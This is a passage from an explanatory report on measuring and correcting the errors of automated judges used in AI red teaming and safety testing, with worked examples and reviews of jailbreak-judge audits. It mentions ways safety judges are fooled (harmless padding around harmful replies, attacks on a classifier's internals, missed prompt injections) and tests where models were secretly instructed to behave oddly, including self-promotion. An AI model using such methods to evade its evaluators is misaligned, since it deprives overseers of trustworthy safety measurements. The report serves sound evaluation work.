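| Mock and colleagues | Ten clinicians, three per conversation | 30 conversations, 658 items | Alpha 0.55 |
| *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* | Two radiologists | 865 answer options | 59.8% for "high-risk", 79.4% for "unsafe" |
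| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 replies, eight ratings each | Alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |

The contrast between Bentley's and Jafari's results is the most puzzling, because both studies used qualified clinicians, trained them on a rubric, and covered suicide risk. Jafari and colleagues also report intraclass correlations of 0.087 to 0.295. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

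The worst result was on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Bentley and colleagues' rubric settles this question in advance by classing a failure to mention being an AI as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. Their clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, so they could agree on the rating even if they privately disagreed with the policy. The clinicians also all worked for the company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues gave them feedback along the way. Any of these differences could explain the higher agreement. To find out which one does, the same clinicians would have to use both rubrics.

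Even with the detailed form, the clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

Biology experts sometimes settle disagreements by leaving out whatever they can't agree on. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 prompts to test whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer legitimate ones. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and win consensus approval. This is sensible for a test with right and wrong answers, but it probably removes some of the borderline questions where a judge most needs guidance.

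### Noise or a contested standard

One view is that graders disagree mostly because they make mistakes. People get tired, skip a line of the rubric or misremember a definition, but these mistakes cancel out if enough people grade each reply.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that three annotators failed to reach a unanimous label for non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 43 for harassment. In cases where most annotators disagreed with most models, the researchers found annotators filing a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when both categories applied. Better training would reduce this error. Three models reading the same definitions failed to agree on non-violent crime in only 84 of every 1,000 conversations, although models can also agree because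 they share a mistake.

The other view is that disagreement shows where the standard itself is in dispute. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists and found that one put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. An average of their ratings can describe a position that none of them holds. The researchers doubt that more discussion would help, since it might only teach the experts to conform.

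They also report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although in their table it is marginally higher for replies about hallucinations. If they are right that the standard is in dispute, the labels are least settled on the topics where mistakes do the most harm.

However, some of the paper's evidence is hard to interpret, because it describes every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. The psychiatrist who was strict about limits gave an average score of 4.73 for severity of harm, so this psychiatrist found the replies either almost harmless or nearly all extremely dangerous. The first seems likelier for mainstream chatbots, and it would undermine the paper's description of this psychiatrist as consistently the most worried.

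A team can partly separate the two explanations by asking people to judge some of the same replies again a few weeks later. If a dietitian changes her mind about the granola, at least some of the disagreement is noise. If both dietitians repeat their opposite verdicts, they probably have different standards. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators matched their own earlier ratings 82% of the time, so a good deal of noise is normal. Jafari and colleagues didn't repeat any replies, so they can't tell how much of the disagreement in their study was noise.

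### What disagreement means for a judge

If graders disagree only because of random mistakes, adding graders makes the yardstick more accurate. Suppose each dietitian gives the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two dietitians will agree on 82% of the replies. A perfect judge would agree with one dietitian 90% of the time, and with the majority of three about 97% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and a low score against a single grader may be partly due to the grader's mistakes.

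When graders disagree about the standard itself, adding more of them doesn't help in the same way. If 60% of dietitians would flag a reply and 40% would pass it, no verdict can match more than 60% of them, however many the supermarket hires. Calibrating the judge to the majority label just makes it agree with the larger group.

Bentley and colleagues' data give an example of such a limit. Their clinicians gave 1,350 ratings, and the most any judge could have matched was 1,235 (91.5%), by always picking the most common rating for each item. GPT-4o matched 1,118 (83%), which is well short of that maximum but about as often as pairs of clinicians matched each other.

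The limit also varies by subject, which a single overall figure would hide. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of models in South Asian languages, the kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts.

For disputed replies, a team could have the judge predict what share of graders would flag them. This requires labels that preserve the spread of opinion, such as those in DICES-990, a set of 990 adversarial conversations. *SimBench* (2025) describes the set as having 173 raters from the United States and India. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, and sending the replies they disagree on to a person.

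The supermarket could also decide the matter itself, as Bentley and colleagues did in their rubric with reminders about being an AI. It might rule that granola with a label warning is acceptable and have the dietitians grade by that rule even if they disagree with it. The dietitians would probably agree with each other more often, and the judge with them, but customers with allergies might still think the rule is wrong.

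## How an automated judge is fitted to human labels and its errors corrected

The supermarket can use the dietitians' labels to adjust its judge so that it makes fewer mistakes. It can also use them to estimate how many mistakes remain and correct the reported rate for them. These two uses need separate labels, because a judge tends to make fewer mistakes on the replies used to adjust it than on new ones.

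### The procedure in order

Suppose again that the attacker model has collected 5,000 replies and the dietitians have time to label 400, but this time about a fifth of the replies are violations. A random sample of 400 will then contain plenty of violations.

The sample has to cover every target, type of attack and harm that the judge will grade. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teaming experts labelled 600 attempted jailbreaks of four models in areas such as biology, explosives and hacking. The automated judge agreed with them in 89% of cases but missed a third of the biology jailbreaks, which the overall figure alone would not have shown. The labellers weren't biologists, so some of those misses could be labelling errors.

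Next, the team randomly splits the labels into 200 for tuning and 200 for testing. Rewordings of the same request should stay in the same set, or the test will contain near-copies of replies used to tune the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informal changes count as tuning. Someone who reads a few disagreements between the judge and the human labels and then edits the prompt can no longer use those labels for testing.

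The judge then grades the tuning half, and a dietitian reads every disagreement. If the judge passed a reply suggesting hummus, the team can add a graded example to the rubric or list the dishes that contain sesame under another name. If it flagged granola with a label warning, the rubric probably explains that rule badly. If it scored most violations around 0.4 and most acceptable replies around 0.1, its scores already separate the two, and the team only needs to lower the threshold at which a score counts as a violation.

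Sometimes the dietitian, not the judge, made the mistake. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, people relabeled every disputed reply blind, which keeps them from deferring to the judge. But nobody rechecks replies that the person and the judge both got wrong, so the corrections can make the judge look more accurate than it is. Relabeling some undisputed replies as well would show how common shared mistakes are.

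*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by an international network of government AI institutes, recommends recording what each revision changed, why, and with what effect. The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes red teaming, but such a record is just as useful here.

When revisions stop helping, the team freezes the model version, rubric and threshold, and runs the judge once on the other 200 replies. If the result is poor and the team revises the judge again, those replies become tuning data too, and the dietitians must label new ones. Finally, the team sets a rule for sending doubtful replies to a person.

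### Four measures from one table

Suppose the test produces these counts.

| Dietitians' label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Acceptable | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

- Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags: 36/40, or 90%.
- Recall is another name for sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes: 136/160, or 85%.
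- Precision is the share of flagged replies that are violations: 36/60, or 60%.

The judge and the dietitians agree on 172 of the 200 replies (86%), with a kappa of 0.63.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 2% of replies were violations, the same judge would have a precision of about 11%. Its sensitivity and specificity could stay the same, which makes them better figures to reuse across tests.

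Sampling can distort a judge's measured error rates. When most replies pass, a team that labels 100 flagged replies and 100 passed ones will have too many flagged replies in its sample. A judge with a specificity of 85% could then appear to have one of about 71%, unless the team weights the two groups by their real proportions.

The estimate of sensitivity is also rough, since it comes from only 40 violations. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%.

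### Agreement and calibrated probabilities

Many judges give a probability with each verdict. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often violations occur, so about 80% of the replies scored 0.8 should be violations.

A judge's verdicts can match human labels perfectly even when its scores are poorly calibrated. If it scored every violation 0.55 and every acceptable reply 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 would separate them without error, but the scores would greatly understate how reliable the verdicts were. A judge that scored every reply 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated if 20% of replies were violations, but its scores would not help identify them.

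To check calibration, a team groups labelled replies by score and compares the average score in each group with the actual share of violations. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which researchers also use for guard models, the specialised classifiers that screen prompts and replies for unsafe content:

expected calibration error = Σ (replies in group / all replies) × |average score − share of violations|

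The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each score's odds by a number, the temperature, fitted to labelled data. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.98 (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 0.875 (odds of 7 to 1). *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one fitted temperature reduced a judge's calibration error from 0.235–0.402, depending on the benchmark, to 0.032–0.062.

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it does not change any verdict made at that threshold. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) examined detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. One detector gave the attacks it missed an average 98.9% probability of being harmless. Scaling made these scores less extreme but did not recover any of the missed attacks.

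A well-calibrated model can still miss much of the harmful content it is meant to catch. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared moderation models on seven safety benchmarks. Of the five models in its main ranking, the one with the lowest calibration error also had the highest miss rate, failing to flag 54% of harmful content.

Calibrated scores are useful for choosing a threshold. If the supermarket considers a missed allergen nine times as bad as a needless alarm, it should flag every reply with at least a 10% chance of being a violation. If the scores are uncalibrated, replies that score 0.1 may be violations far more or less than 10% of the time.

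### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The supermarket's judge flags 30% of replies, but only 20% are violations. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

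The rate a judge is expected to report is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The team can then solve for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 30% of cases and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the corrected estimate of the true rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%.

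The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags acceptable replies at the same rate as violations, in which case its verdicts contain no information. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

Now suppose the supermarket tests a new assistant that is exactly as safe, with a true violation rate of 20%. The new assistant writes long, chatty replies full of allergy warnings, which the judge often mistakes for violations. The judge's specificity falls to 0.75, but nobody notices because the new replies haven't been labelled.

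The judge now flags 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 38%. The team applies the old correction and gets (0.38 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75, or about 31%, so the new assistant seems about 50% more dangerous than the old one. The correction makes the comparison worse, widening the gap between the two assistants from 8 points to nearly 11. With the right specificity, the formula would have given (0.38 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.65 = 20%.

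Checking a judge's overall accuracy may not reveal errors that distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The expected success rates measured with this judge are 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

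*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which the correction gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Judges graded two small models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge's J was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

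Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before applying the same correction to them. In biology, this check showed a clear difference. In maths it showed no clear difference, but the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between two models that were practically tied. A shared correction can therefore be unsafe even when the check is passed, especially if the models are close.

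### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The team takes the judge's average over many replies, then adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on a labelled few:

estimate = judge's average on many replies + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled replies

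If a violation counts as 1 and an acceptable reply as 0, the supermarket judge's verdicts average 0.30. In the table of counts, the judge missed 4 violations, each a difference of +1, and wrongly flagged 24 replies, each a difference of −1. The average difference is (4 − 24) / 200 = −0.10, so the corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

This works however biased the judge is, and also for numeric scores, such as 1 to 10. It depends on the labelled replies being a random sample of the replies the team wants to measure. If the dietitians label whichever replies look interesting, the difference will reflect which replies they chose as well as the judge's errors.

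Labels from an old target can mislead as well. The table shows what happens if the supermarket keeps using its original labels.

| Replies to grade | True rate | Judge flags | Old Rogan–Gladen correction | Old prediction-powered correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Safer assistant, same judge errors | 5% | 19% | 5% | 9% |
| Equally safe assistant, lower specificity | 20% | 38% | 31% | 28% |

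Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because, as the second row shows, its result stays correct when violations become rarer or more common, as long as the judge's error rates on violating and non-violating replies stay the same. Fiedler's results show that these error rates often shift when the model changes. A red team testing a new target should therefore label a fresh random sample of that target's replies. With such a sample, prediction-powered inference gives the right answer on average in all three rows.

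### How many labels are enough

The supermarket has 200 labelled test replies and 4,600 replies that only the judge has graded. The approximate 95% margins below are calculated with the variance formulas for these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Estimate | Margin, in points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 30% | ±1.3 | The judge's errors cancel out |
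| 200 human labels alone | 20% | ±5.5 | Labelled replies are a random sample |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% | ±6.6 | Sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the labelled sample |
| Prediction-powered | 20% | ±5.2 | Labelled replies are a random sample of those being measured |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 20% | ±4.3 | As above |

The raw rate is wrong, even though it has by far the smallest margin of error. Judging more replies would shrink that margin further but would not make the rate more accurate.

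The tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. If the judge is useless, PPI++ uses only the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes very unstable.

In prediction-powered inference, the squared margin is the sum of two parts. One shrinks as the judge grades more replies, and the other, which is much larger here, shrinks as people label more. Having the judge grade ten times as many replies would only reduce the untuned margin from 5.2 to 5.0 points, while doubling the number of labelled replies would reduce it to about 3.8.

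Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels a tuned estimate is worth, where ρ is the correlation between human labels and the judge's verdicts:

effective labels = labelled replies / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labelled replies / all replies))

For the supermarket's judge, ρ² is about 0.43, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate about as precise as 340 human labels alone. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would raise that equivalent to roughly 670. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning judges below about 0.2.

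However, the dietitians also labelled 200 random replies for tuning. If the supermarket averages all 400 human labels, the margin is about ±3.9 points, narrower than for any method in the table. Tuning this judge therefore wasn't worth the effort for estimating a single overall rate. It becomes worthwhile if the supermarket reuses the tuned judge on many versions of the assistant, or wants to find individual violations among the 4,600 replies nobody has read.

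Lee and colleagues tested seven real automated judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was good enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from human labels alone. One judge was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition in a comparison, and his software won't report corrected results with fewer than 15. Thirty is still very few, and the untuned margin for the supermarket's judge would be about ±13 points. If the judge happens to match all 30 labels, the correction treats it as perfect, so Arawjo proposes adding two invented replies per condition, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it misses.

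### Why high agreement doesn't remove the need for correction

Arawjo's simulations suggest that the correction is needed even when the judge and the experts agree closely. He used a biased judge's raw verdicts to compare conditions that were really equal. Statistical tests should have reported a difference 5% of the time, but they did so about 37% of the time when kappa was 0.81, which counts as almost perfect agreement.

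Kappa measures how often the judge's verdicts on individual replies match the human labels. A judge can match nearly all of them and still make most of its few mistakes in favour of one condition. In a large enough sample, that bias will produce a statistically significant but spurious difference between conditions.

In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses invented data, a developer tries to make a chatbot's feedback plainer. The judge's agreement with the human looks excellent, but the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Because the plainer version is shorter, the two versions seem tied. After a correction based on 15 human labels per version, the plainer one is 1.43 points ahead on a 25-point scale, close to the true gap of 1.5.

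Some uncertainty remains after correction. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that ordinary confidence intervals ignore the effects of the judge's prompt wording, the randomness of its output, and the choice of judge model. The supermarket could roughly estimate these effects by rescoring a few hundred replies with a reworded rubric and a different judge.

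### Repeated attempts

When a request counts as successful if any of several attempts works, each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to record a false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that, if the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success follows the same formula as the chance of at least one real one. With the supermarket's false-alarm rate of 15% and ten attempts per request, an assistant that never broke a rule would appear to fail on about 80% of requests (1 − 0.85^10).

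Correcting the rate for single replies doesn't solve this. The team needs human labels for whole sets of attempts, so that it can compare the judge's verdict on a request with the true one. The supermarket might have a dietitian read all ten replies for each of 50 randomly chosen requests.

Stopping an attack at the first flagged reply is also a problem, because the judge then determines which replies others can grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request. It also corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. For the supermarket's single replies, this gives 30% × 60% = 18%, which removes the false alarms but leaves out violations the judge missed.

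### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce errors. If three judges were each right 86% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, however. If one model doesn't connect hummus with sesame, others trained on similar text may not either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

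k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The dependence was even stronger among the high-accuracy frontier judges the researchers tested, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, a difference between two systems looked significant only if they ignored the shared errors.

Other studies found that a panel of judges gained little over one good judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the panel never meaningfully outperformed its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median verdict of several judges with the best single judge on seven sets of graded material, and the median was not clearly better on any of them. It also found that in 82 of 83 cases where a specialised judging model was confidently wrong, the median of three general models gave the same wrong answer. Some of these apparent errors may be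 mistakes in the human labels, but either way the panel could not have exposed them.

A panel can still be useful if the team uses labelled replies to choose the voting rule, as Hossain and colleagues suggest. If one flag is enough to count as a violation, the panel will miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms, which may suit the supermarket's allergy tests. The panel has its own sensitivity and specificity, and the violation rate it reports needs the same corrections as a single judge's.

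### Trained classifiers

With enough labels, a team can train a classifier for its own rules instead of writing a rubric for a general model. Such a classifier is often small and cheap to run. It also stays the same until somebody retrains it, whereas a company may update or withdraw a model it offers online. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a small classifier, trained to decide whether answers matched a known solution, had nearly perfect calibration after modest temperature scaling.

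A model that classifies content well can still give unreliable confidence scores. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best guard models at separating safe from unsafe content, but their confidence scores were less reliable than those of some weaker classifiers.

Ready-made guard models need no further training, but they are built on someone else's definition of harm. Hu found that they raised fewer false alarms than general models, but that several missed more harmful content than general models did on subjects they weren't designed for. A guard trained on hate speech and weapons would probably pass a reply that suggests hummus for a child with a sesame allergy. The supermarket would need to train a classifier on its own examples, and 200 tuning labels are unlikely to be enough.

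### Sending doubtful replies to people

A judge can also abstain, leaving the replies it is least sure about to a person or a more capable model. In Jung, Brahman and Choi's *Trust or Escalate* (2024), cheap models decide the cases they are confident enough about and pass the rest to stronger ones. The researchers set the confidence thresholds to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding nearly 80% of the cases.

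Such a guarantee applies to cases like those used to set the threshold. This one was for judgements about which of two replies people prefer, and violations in red teaming are often much rarer than either answer to that question.

Abstention works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. Hu tested this by comparing the replies in which a model had the least confidence with the same number chosen at random. Sending the low-confidence replies to people reduced the remaining errors for every model, but by very different amounts. The prompt-injection detector had almost 99% confidence in its answers on the attacks it missed, so most of those attacks would not have been sent to people.

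The supermarket should therefore send its dietitian a random sample of the replies the judge confidently passed, as well as the doubtful ones. The same precaution applies to panels. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies fact-checking panels, treats some unanimous approvals as risky and checks them against outside evidence.

The doubtful replies that the judge sends to a human aren't a random sample, so the final rate has to count them separately. Suppose the judge sends 500 of the 5,000 replies to the dietitian, who finds 200 violations. The team has to correct the judge's rate on the other 4,500 using human labels for a random sample of those 4,500. If the corrected rate is 18%, those replies contain about 810 violations, and the overall rate is (200 + 810) / 5,000, or about 20%.

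### What to publish with a corrected rate

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide reporting checklists. Combined with Chouldechova and colleagues' advice on separate error rates, they suggest that a red team should publish:

- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings
- how the team chose the replies for human labelling, who labelled them, and how well the labellers agreed
- which labels the team used for tuning, and confirmation that it kept them out of the test
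- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each target and attack, with confidence intervals
- the raw rate, the corrected rate and the name of the correction
- whether each target had its own labels
- which sources of uncertainty the margin includes

Fiedler adds that a team with a poor judge should weaken its claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most convenient answer. If the supermarket has labels for only one of two assistants, it can report how often the judge flagged each, but it shouldn't say which is safer.

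## Whether a calibrated judge stays accurate on new models and attacks

Labelling fresh replies for every new assistant is expensive, so the supermarket would save its dietitians a lot of work if a judge that did well on last year's assistant were just as accurate on this year's. The risk is distribution shift, a difference between the replies a team used to check its judge and the replies it later uses the judge to label. In red teaming, the shift can come from a new target, a new attack or a new type of harm, and often from several at once.

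Published checks of judges disagree widely. Some found close agreement with people, while one found judges barely better than a coin toss.

### Checks with favourable results

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated red teaming method that gives the attacker model a persona but no seed prompt. The judge was Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta. To check it, three experts independently labelled 200 items from AutoRed's own dataset and 200 from ReNeLLM, an earlier method that rewrites existing harmful requests. The experts followed Llama Guard's guidelines, and the majority label counted as correct.

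The table shows each judge's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect judge.

| Judge | AutoRed items | ReNeLLM items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Llama Guard 2 did best on both sets, so it was a reasonable choice. But its score fell by 0.09 when the attack changed from AutoRed to ReNeLLM, while Qwen's rose by 0.28. A team that tested the two judges only on AutoRed items would have greatly overestimated the difference between them on ReNeLLM items.

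Diao and colleagues don't report how often the experts in this check agreed with each other, or give separate results for each target. F1 doesn't count acceptable replies that the judge correctly passed, so readers can't calculate specificity from it.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested a hate-speech judge on new replies. The judge matched human labels on 86.4% of an existing set of 7,838 replies and on 87.6% of a sample of 900 newly generated ones, 100 from each of nine models. On the simpler question of whether a reply was hateful, sensitivity stayed at 92% and precision fell from 82% to 79%.

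Precision fell only because a smaller share of the new set was hate speech. The published figures imply that hate speech made up about 47% of the old set and 26% of the new one. They also imply that the judge became better at passing acceptable replies, with specificity rising from about 82% to 91%. This is good evidence that a judge can stay accurate on new replies, at least for one type of harm.

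Anthropic's Bloom is a companion to Petri, the auditing tool described earlier. It generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and counts how often the target shows it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86. According to Anthropic, the figure was 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B.

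The researchers had already refined the judge's prompt by looking at the mistakes of the two leading Claude models, which they acknowledge probably helped those models. The low scores of some other models suggest that a prompt tuned for one judge model may work poorly with another. The sample also has only 40 transcripts, so the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and each behaviour has only three or four transcripts on average.

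A judge can also have a high rank correlation with human scores and still be consistently too lenient. Bloom counts a behaviour as present if the score is at least 7 out of 10. A judge that scored every transcript two points too low would have a perfect rank correlation but would miss every true 7 and 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on low and high scores.

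They also ran a test that required no human labels. They gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, then compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The test shows that Bloom as a whole can detect large, deliberate differences, but real differences between two models may be much smaller.

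*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which studies temporal and linguistic weaknesses in language models, compared its judge with two safety experts on 270 replies. The judge agreed with the human labels on 86.7%. The paper gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, and concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds.

But those two rates are shares of all 270 replies. Together with the reported precision of 94.4%, they imply that about 195 replies were violations and 75 were acceptable. The judge missed 26 of the violations and wrongly flagged 10 of the acceptable replies, which is about 13% in each case. It therefore understated the violation rate in this sample, which was mostly violations. If only 10% of a model's replies were violations, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 21% of them all, so the published rates for safer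 models could easily be too high. The pooled figures also can't show whether the judge was less accurate in one language than another.

### An audit of 6,642 flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, reports the most pessimistic result. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to attacks that optimise a prompt over many steps.

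An existing judge, StrongREJECT, then screened the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged. The researchers graded 2,370 replies themselves. Paid labellers who had passed a short quiz graded 4,272. The scale ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The labels measured willingness to comply, so a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

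People judged 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies flagged by StrongREJECT to be harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five. The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but it seems to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

The researchers next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For the main comparison, they selected 2,746 replies so that half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on this sample, and the judges averaged 57%, or 53% according to one caption.

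Schwinn and colleagues examined three kinds of shift:

- Target: the judges found replies from the smaller models slightly harder to grade than those from the larger ones.
- Attack: accuracy differed considerably between attacks, but the order depended on the target. When the researchers simply asked for harmful content, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model.
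- Type of harm: accuracy varied between broad categories and even more between individual requests. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers calculated the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's figure ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

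These errors can change which attack looks best. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, correcting for the judge's precision moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest. That correction suits an attack that stops at its first flagged reply, but it underestimates the success of one that collects several, because the chance that at least one of them is real is higher than the precision for a single reply.

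The audit also found little sign that replies became more harmful as the attacks optimised their prompts. The screening may partly explain this, since it probably reduced the share of refusals and so made replies from early in an attack look more harmful than they otherwise would.

Besides correcting for precision and collecting several flagged replies, Schwinn and colleagues propose two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. JudgeStressTest, meant for testing new judges, contains 971 replies on which at most one of the four judges was right.

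Some of ReliableBench's 13-point gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels that they used to measure the improvement. ReliableBench also covers less, because it drops requests that are hard to grade. If the supermarket tested its judge only on peanuts in peanut butter, the judge would look more accurate, but the supermarket wouldn't learn how accurate it is on hummus.

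### The HarmBench labels

The HarmBench classifier did much better in another study from the same year. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested it on HarmBench's own validation set of 596 replies, each labelled by majority vote of three people. Gao compared the classifier with three small general-purpose models, each given a short rubric.

The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's results, shows what success rate each judge would report for the same replies.

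| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier missed very little harm but raised too many false alarms. The general-purpose judges made the opposite mistake, and two of them missed most of the harm. A paper using either of those two could describe a target as very safe when it had broken the rules nearly half the time. Multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, as Gao recommends for the classifier, would make these underestimates worse.

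Gao did not tune the rubric for the general-purpose judges and acknowledges that its wording could explain some of the misses. All three judges are also far smaller than the models most companies would use as judges today. The results are therefore stronger evidence of the danger of using an unchecked judge than of how general-purpose models perform as a group.

The study also found that adding harmless text around an unchanged harmful reply often changed the general-purpose judges' verdicts. The classifier mostly resisted this, but it was vulnerable to an attack that used its internal workings. Two people checked a sample of the altered replies and confirmed that the harmful content was still there. A judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may therefore be inaccurate on replies altered to mislead it.

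### Changing the judge and nothing else

In Gao's study, the judges graded the same replies, so the differences in their grades came from the judges themselves. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) did the same on a larger scale with Garak, the NVIDIA tool that comes with its own prompts and evaluators. Most of these evaluators use fixed rules, such as searching for certain words. One keyword rule counted a refusal as a successful attack.

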